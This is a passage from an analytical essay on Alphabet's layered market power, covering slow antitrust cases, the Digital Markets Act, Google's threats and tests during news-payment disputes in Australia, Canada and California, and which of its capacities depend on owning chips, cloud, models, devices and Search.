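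The American search case ran into the same problem. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the appeal will probably last into 2027. Google's AI changes much faster. In October and November 2026, Google presented a new Gemini 4 model about every two and a half weeks. That autumn was unusually busy, but at the same pace Google would have presented about 100 models between the complaint and the final judgment in December 2025.

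A slow case can still influence later products. Judge Mehta extended his ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app, which did not exist when the case began. Contracts and default settings also tend to last for years, so they may still be in place when a court rules. But the wording of an AI summary can change overnight, so a court order to correct it would often concern a version that users no longer saw.

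The Digital Markets Act is quicker because the Commission does not first have to prove that Google harmed competition. Britain took a similar approach in 2025, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, covering AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. The CMA can now impose duties on Google, such as ranking results fairly, without finding that it broke the law. But each duty requires a separate decision, and requiring Google to treat businesses fairly in search results does not guarantee that it will describe a referendum fairly.

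Large customers can protect themselves more easily than they can protect the public. A bank that finds a fault in Gemini can complain to its account manager, withhold new business and eventually move to another cloud. But it cannot know what Gemini tells voters, and has little commercial reason to ask. Samsung and Apple have more influence over what ordinary people use, since each can offer a different assistant, but Google shares revenue with both.

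Users can leave at once, but few would notice if a summary of a school measure left out its expiry date. If Google made that change a week before the vote, no court or regulator in the table would normally finish an investigation in time. An employee who understood the change, or a campaign or newspaper that happened to be checking the answers, would be best placed to act. They could make the change public, but only Google could correct the summary before polling day.

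The US government can move faster when it treats AI as a security matter. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 it effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by placing them under export controls, then released them after the company strengthened their security. In August the White House declined to publish the framework it would use to review new models. The government could use this power to stop a dangerous version of Gemini within days. It could also threaten to delay a safe version until Google changed how the model answered political questions, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing.

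## Which capacities need the whole combination

Google can threaten to withdraw a service from a country whose laws it opposes, as it did in Australia in 2021. It had no AI summaries then and its cloud business was far smaller, so it evidently did not need every layer to make that threat. Imagining Alphabet without each layer in turn shows which of its capacities do depend on the combination.

### Removing one layer at a time

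Suppose Alphabet has to sell one layer to an independent company at a fair price. It keeps the rest and can buy what it needs from the new owner on the same terms as anyone else. "Devices" means Android and Chrome, and "Search" includes AI Overviews and AI Mode.

A capacity survives if Alphabet could do much the same a year later. It weakens if Alphabet would reach fewer people, know less or need another company's agreement. It disappears if Alphabet could do no more than any other large company. These are judgements, and a reasonable reader could classify some capacities differently.

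| Capacity | Without chips | Without cloud | Without models | Without devices | Without Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an assistant for a population | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weakens | Weakens |
| Admitting or excluding rival agents | Survives | Survives | Survives | Disappears | Survives |
| Shaping answers on public matters | Survives | Survives | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
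| Profiling people across services | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weakens | Weakens |
| Rationing computing power among AI developers | Weakens | Weakens | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Withdrawing a service to bargain with a government | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weakens |

None of the six capacities needs all five layers. Chips and cloud matter to only one capacity, while devices and Search matter to four each. Selling Android and Chrome is the only sale that would end a capacity outright, because Alphabet could then no longer decide which assistants may act in other companies' apps. It could still keep assistants out of Gmail, as any company can with its own app.

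Alphabet could choose an assistant for a population without having its own model. Apple already does this, and has picked Google's model for Siri. Without Gemini, Alphabet could put another company's assistant on Android. It would lose some control over what that assistant said, so selling its models would weaken its hold on answers. It would still rank web pages, decide when a summary appears and instruct the supplier's model on what to put first, though the supplier could object.

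The verdicts on profiling don't show how far one layer can substitute for another. If Alphabet lost Search, it would still have mail, photographs, YouTube viewing and phone data, and losing Android would leave it with searches. But losing a layer could weaken profiling considerably. In the hypothetical case of the Florida teacher, removing her search for strike penalties lowers the probability that she is an organiser from 56% to 20%.

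Chip design and data centres can also partly substitute for each other. If Alphabet stopped designing chips, it could buy Nvidia's and still choose who rented them. If it sold its data centres, it could still choose who bought its TPUs but could no longer switch them off. Selling DeepMind would leave this capacity intact but remove the main reason to abuse it, because Google would have no model of its own to favour.

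A defender of the concentration view could object that removing layers one at a time misses how they together close off people's alternatives. Suppose that 100 voters distrust a slanted AI Overview enough to check it, and that 60 of them ask the assistant on their phone while 40 look elsewhere. All 100 would get an independent answer if different companies ran Search and the assistant, but only 40 would if Google ran both. This effect does come from combining layers, but the layers involved are Search, devices and models, so it would be the same if Google rented every chip.

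### Companies with fewer layers

Nvidia is mainly a chip company, but it probably has more power than Google to decide which developers can train large models, because it sells most of the world's AI chips. It has little of the other five capacities because it has no widely used assistant, search engine or phone system. It also sells most of its chips outright, so it cannot easily stop customers from using them once it has sold them.

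OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power and has no phone operating system, but it shapes the answers that more than a billion people get each month and can learn a great deal about them from their conversations. It also threatened to withdraw from the European Union in May 2023, when Sam Altman said it might leave if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to go. Without an operating system, however, OpenAI can't decide which agents work on other companies' phones.

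Microsoft comes closest to Alphabet, with a large cloud, Windows, Office, the Bing search engine, and its own chips and models. It could exercise some version of all six capacities on computers, though not on phones. But its Copilot assistant has not become as popular as ChatGPT, even though Microsoft built it into Windows. Owning many layers helps a company reach people, but they may still prefer a competitor's product.

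### The disputes over paying for news

Since 2020, several governments have tried to make platforms pay publishers for news. Google's responses are the best evidence of how it bargains with governments, because it made its threats in public and tested some of them on users.

Australia proposed a code under which a platform and a publisher that could not agree on a payment would each make a final offer, and a panel would normally pick one. Dearman and Pyburne's briefing for the Australian parliament, *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21*, describes the pop-up messages that Google put on its products in August 2020. The messages linked to a letter warning that the code would make Search and YouTube "dramatically worse". The head of the competition regulator replied that the letter contained misinformation.

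In January 2021 Google began experiments that changed the news some Australians saw in Search. Each reached about 1% of users, and The Conversation's *Google is leading a vast covert human experiment* puts the number affected at at least 160,000. On 22 January Google's head in Australia, Mel Silva, told senators that the code as drafted would leave the company no real choice but to stop offering Search there. Silva also said that 95% of Australian internet searches went through Google, according to DW's *Google threatens to block search engine in Australia* (2021).

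Google stayed in Australia. After ministers spoke to Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg, the government specified that publishers would receive lump sums, not a payment for each click, and clarified that the panel must consider the platforms' costs. The Independent's *Australia to amend laws to make Google and Facebook pay* (2021) adds that Google had just agreed to pay Seven West Media, whose chairman credited the threat of the code for the deal.

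Facebook went further and blocked news in Australia. The Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) describes the further concessions the government made as Facebook agreed to restore it. Before placing a platform under the code, ministers would have to consider the deals it had already made and give it a month's notice. Mediation would come before arbitration. Google benefited from these changes too, but the timing suggests that the government made them because of Facebook's block.

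Publishers also did well. The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) says Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, made more than 30 deals in the code's first year. Press reports valued them at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. About A$70 million of that came from Meta, which leaves A$130 million to A$180 million from Google.

In Canada, Google tested removing news before parliament had passed a similar law. *Google News blocks 1m users in warning shot for Canada legislators* (Turvill, 2023) reports that the test affected fewer than 4% of Canadian users, probably more than a million people, for about five weeks. Google later threatened to block news throughout the country. On 29 November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation (St-Onge, 2023, *Statement by Minister St-Onge on next steps for the Online News Act*).

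Google and the government both gave ground, although *Google blinks first in its war with Canada* (Thanthong-Knight, 2023) presents the outcome as Google's retreat. The government's earlier formula, 4% of a platform's Canadian revenue, would have cost Google C$172 million a year, according to Daily Hive's *A new news deal* (2023). The final rules replaced bargaining with a fund, as *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (Crabbe-Field, Sivarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains. The Government of Canada's *Implementing the Online News Act* reports that 459 news businesses shared more than C$96 million in the first year.

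California's legislature considered two bills in 2024. One would have made platforms pay publishers, and the other would have charged large technology companies a fee to raise $500 million a year to support hiring local journalists. Google objected that it would have to pay for sending news sites free traffic, according to The Markup's *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024). Google announced in *Why the California Journalism Preservation Act is putting support of the news* that it would remove links to Californian news sites for a "small percentage" of users in the state, without saying how many. It also paused new investment in Californian news.

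Local News Matters, a Californian news site, reports that Google also said it might stop funding non-profit newsrooms across the country. The leader of the state senate called the threats "an abuse of power". That August, Google and the sponsor of the payments bill agreed on a voluntary programme. The state and technology companies would together provide about $250 million over five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google, California lawmaker reach deal on journalism fund* (2024). That averages about $50 million a year, a tenth of what the fee would have raised. Google was to contribute $30 million in the first year, including $10 million for existing journalism grants and $5 million for an AI programme, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

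### What news is worth to Google

A threat to remove news works best if removing it costs Google little. Google measured that cost in Europe, where platforms already had to pay for longer extracts from articles. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes the test, which ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. Google hid results from 13,409 news domains for 1% of users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, while a control group of the same size saw the usual results. The test covered Search, Google News and Discover, a feed of articles that appears on Android phones.

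In the last four weeks, 0.77% fewer people in the test group used Search each day. Advertising revenue from Search was 0.02% higher, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. People evidently kept using Google for searches that attract advertisers, such as those for flights and florists.

Liu directs economics at Google, and publishers called the research self-serving (Maher, 2025, *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*). Google says an outside firm, Coalfire, confirmed that Google ran the test and did the calculations accurately (Liu, 2025, *Our experiment on the value of European news content*). That answers doubts about the arithmetic but not about the design. Google hid news from 1% of users, who might have blamed a technical fault. If Google removed news for a whole country, newspapers would tell their readers, and some readers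 might move to Bing. The test also counted people as different users when they signed out, so some of the test group may still have seen news.

Even so, the result suggests that Google's threat to remove news is credible, while its threat to withdraw Search is mostly a bluff. The Canadian formula implies that Google earned about C$4.3 billion a year in Canada. If removing news cost it half a percent of that, it would lose around C$21 million, far less than the C$172 million the government first wanted. Leaving the country to avoid the same bill would have meant giving up most of the C$4.3 billion.

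If Google withdrew Search, people would also learn to use its competitors. Dearman and Pyburne expected other platforms to be eager to take Google's place in Australia, and some Americans whom researchers paid to try Bing chose to keep it.

Yet Google agreed to pay Canada almost five times what removing news might have cost it. It did not yet have the European results. It may also have wanted to avoid the anger that Meta faced, or believed that news mattered to its users in ways that advertising revenue did not reflect. Meta has instead blocked news in Canada since 2023, according to Osman and Patriquin (2026), writing for the Canadian news site The Logic. It did so without a phone operating system, a search engine or a cloud business.

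### Whether Android and AI answers would have added to the leverage

Search gave Google most of its leverage in all these disputes, because publishers needed the readers it sent them and the public used it every day. Android played a small part in Canada, where Google's test included Discover on Android devices, according to CTV News' *Google blocking news content for some Canadians in response to government bill*.

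Discover relies on news more than Search does. In a European test, removing news cut Discover's daily users by 5.47%, and the number was still falling when the test ended. Its revenue fell by 2%. Removing news from Discover on Android phones therefore hurts publishers beyond their losses from Search, but it also costs Google more. Withdrawing Android itself would harm a country far more, but it would also hurt Samsung and other phone makers that Google needs, so ministers might doubt that Google would do it.

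With AI answers, Google would probably lose fewer users if it removed news. If it hid a country's newspapers, Gemini could still answer many questions about current events from official websites and foreign reports, so users would have less reason to leave. The European test cannot show how large this effect is, because it ended before Google introduced AI Overviews in Italy, Spain and Poland in March 2025. AI answers also give publishers something new to charge for, and Crabbe-Field and colleagues expect the fight over payment to move to chatbots.

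Google could also withhold individual AI features instead of a whole service. Reuters reports that Google removed features from its European search results to comply with the Digital Markets Act. An executive said this made the service worse for Europeans and that users elsewhere would not notice. Google could hold back a new Gemini feature in the same way and blame a law. That would harm Google much less than closing Search and could still annoy millions of voters.

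Governments can write laws that make some of these threats useless. Platforms could avoid Australia's first code by no longer carrying news. A law passed in August 2026 charges large search and social media companies 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Companies can reduce the charge by 1.5 times what they pay publishers, or by twice what they pay smaller publishers.

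For example, a platform with A$4 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$100 million. It could cancel the charge by spending about A$67 million on deals with large publishers, provided it signed at least eight and no deal offset more than a quarter of the charge. Removing news would not reduce what it owed. The law does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), so a company that runs only a chatbot pays nothing, while Google pays because of Search.

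Google also has support from the US government, which none of its layers provides. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reports that the White House called the draft Australian law "foreign extortion". Australia passed it anyway, but Crabbe-Field and colleagues found that the risk of a trade dispute with the United States had led Canada to drop stricter rules on the transparency of algorithms.

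### Deploying a model without anyone else's consent

Alphabet's capacity to reserve a superior model for its own services seems to depend more on the whole combination. The company could train a model better than any on sale, keep it in-house and run it on its own chips. It could then use the model in Search, Android or Gmail without asking another company's permission.

Google has taken each of these steps separately. It offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first, and it runs Gemini on its own TPUs. It also routinely changes what some users see, and Liu counts 16,871 live experiments in Search in 2023. Google did not need approval from any phone maker or browser company when it hid news from more than a million Canadians.

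A supplier that rents machines to an AI developer might object and cut it off, as SpaceX will be able to do to Anthropic from early 2027, but suppliers seldom use this power. A cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI can measure how busy they are, but would not normally check whether ChatGPT describes a ballot measure fairly. OpenAI can also replace the model behind ChatGPT overnight without asking Apple or Google to approve a new app, because the model runs on servers. So a developer that rents everything is almost as free as Alphabet to change its model's answers, as long as nobody objects.

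The capacity also doesn't require every layer. A company needs enough computing power, a strong model and a large audience, and Meta has all three. It trains models, runs them in its own data centres and offers them in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which more than 3 billion people use. Meta has no major phone operating system or general search engine, and it buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia, though Nvidia can't take them back once they are sold. Alphabet differs from Meta in degree, because it can reach people in more parts of their lives, including their email and their phone's settings.

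Alphabet is also less self-sufficient than this argument assumes. It rents some capacity from SpaceX and depends on TSMC and Broadcom for new chips, although neither could switch off those it already has. A secret model would be most useful while it was better than everyone else's, but rivals overtook Carbon on the public rankings within three weeks. Google may have a larger lead in-house than those rankings show, but outsiders cannot measure it.

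The Australian news test did not stay secret. The Australian Financial Review reported the missing articles, and Google then confirmed it was running experiments. But readers can notice a missing newspaper far more easily than slightly more persuasive arguments from a better model. There is no public evidence that Google has secretly used an unreleased model to influence voters or officials.

Owning the machines would matter most in an open conflict. If the public turned against something OpenAI was doing, its suppliers could refuse to renew their contracts or, if the terms allowed, cut off its access to their machines. No supplier could cut Alphabet off from most of the machines it uses. Alphabet's staff could still refuse to run the model, and a government could order the company to stop.
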